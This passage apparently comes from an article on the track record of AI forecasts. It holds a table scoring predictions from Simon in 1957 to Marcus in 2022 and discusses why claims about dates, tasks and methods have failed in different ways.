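Predictions that AI will "never" do something are also hard to score. In the comments on *AI prediction case study 2*, one reader objects that such a prediction is not testable, and another replies that a single counterexample can refute it. Both have a point, so sceptics who make these predictions will accumulate clear failures over time, but any successes will remain provisional.

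### Tasks, methods and dates

The table scores the main predictions by type of claim. It lists famous cases, so the proportions mean little, but different types of claim failed in different ways.

| Forecaster | Claim | Kind | Strength | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Computer chess champion by 1967 | Date | Flat | 30 years late |
| Gelernter, 1960 | Interesting theorems in number theory by 1963 | Date | Near-certain | Decades late |
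| Dreyfus, 1965 | Little progress at chess on digital computers | Task | Firm | Wrong |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 | Date | Flat | Wrong |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Adding layers to perceptrons is "sterile" | Method | Intuitive judgement | Wrong |
| Lighthill, 1973 | The general-purpose robot is a mirage | Task | Firm | Not yet refuted |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | No unbeatable program that only plays chess | Task | Speculation | Wrong by 1997 |
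| Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | Date | "Completely obvious" | Wrong about the job as a whole |
| Musk, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Date | Flat | Wrong |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | Date | Central estimate | Far too low |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | No Olympiad gold by 2025 | Date | 97.7% | Wrong |
| LeCun, 2022 | Text-only models will never learn that objects move with a table | Task | "Never" | Wrong within about a year |
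| Marcus, 2022 | Scaling may be near diminishing returns | Method | Hedged | Too early; fits pretraining in 2024, not 2026 |

Sceptics' predictions have done worst on tasks that involve only symbols or text. Machines can now play chess, translate, answer everyday questions and do advanced mathematics, usually by a method that the sceptic had not considered. Claims about physical tasks have held for much longer. Lighthill's has held for half a century, and even driverless cars operate only in some places.

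Claims about methods have been more accurate. One layer of adjustable weights was not enough, hand-written rules never produced good translation, and bigger models alone did not solve the MATH benchmark. Such claims tend to be wrong when they extend a known limit to improved versions of the method, as Minsky and Papert's did for networks with more layers. A correct claim about a method is little evidence of what AI will be able to do, because developers can change methods.

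Dates have been the hardest part of AI predictions to get right. From the 1950s to the 2010s, the well-known dates were mostly too early. Since about 2021, forecasts of test scores and mathematical results have mostly been too late, while forecasts of when AI would replace workers or driverless cars would become common have still been too early. Someone who expected slow progress in mathematics because self-driving cars were delayed would have been badly wrong, and someone who now expects AI to progress as quickly in hospitals as it has in mathematics could be just as wrong.
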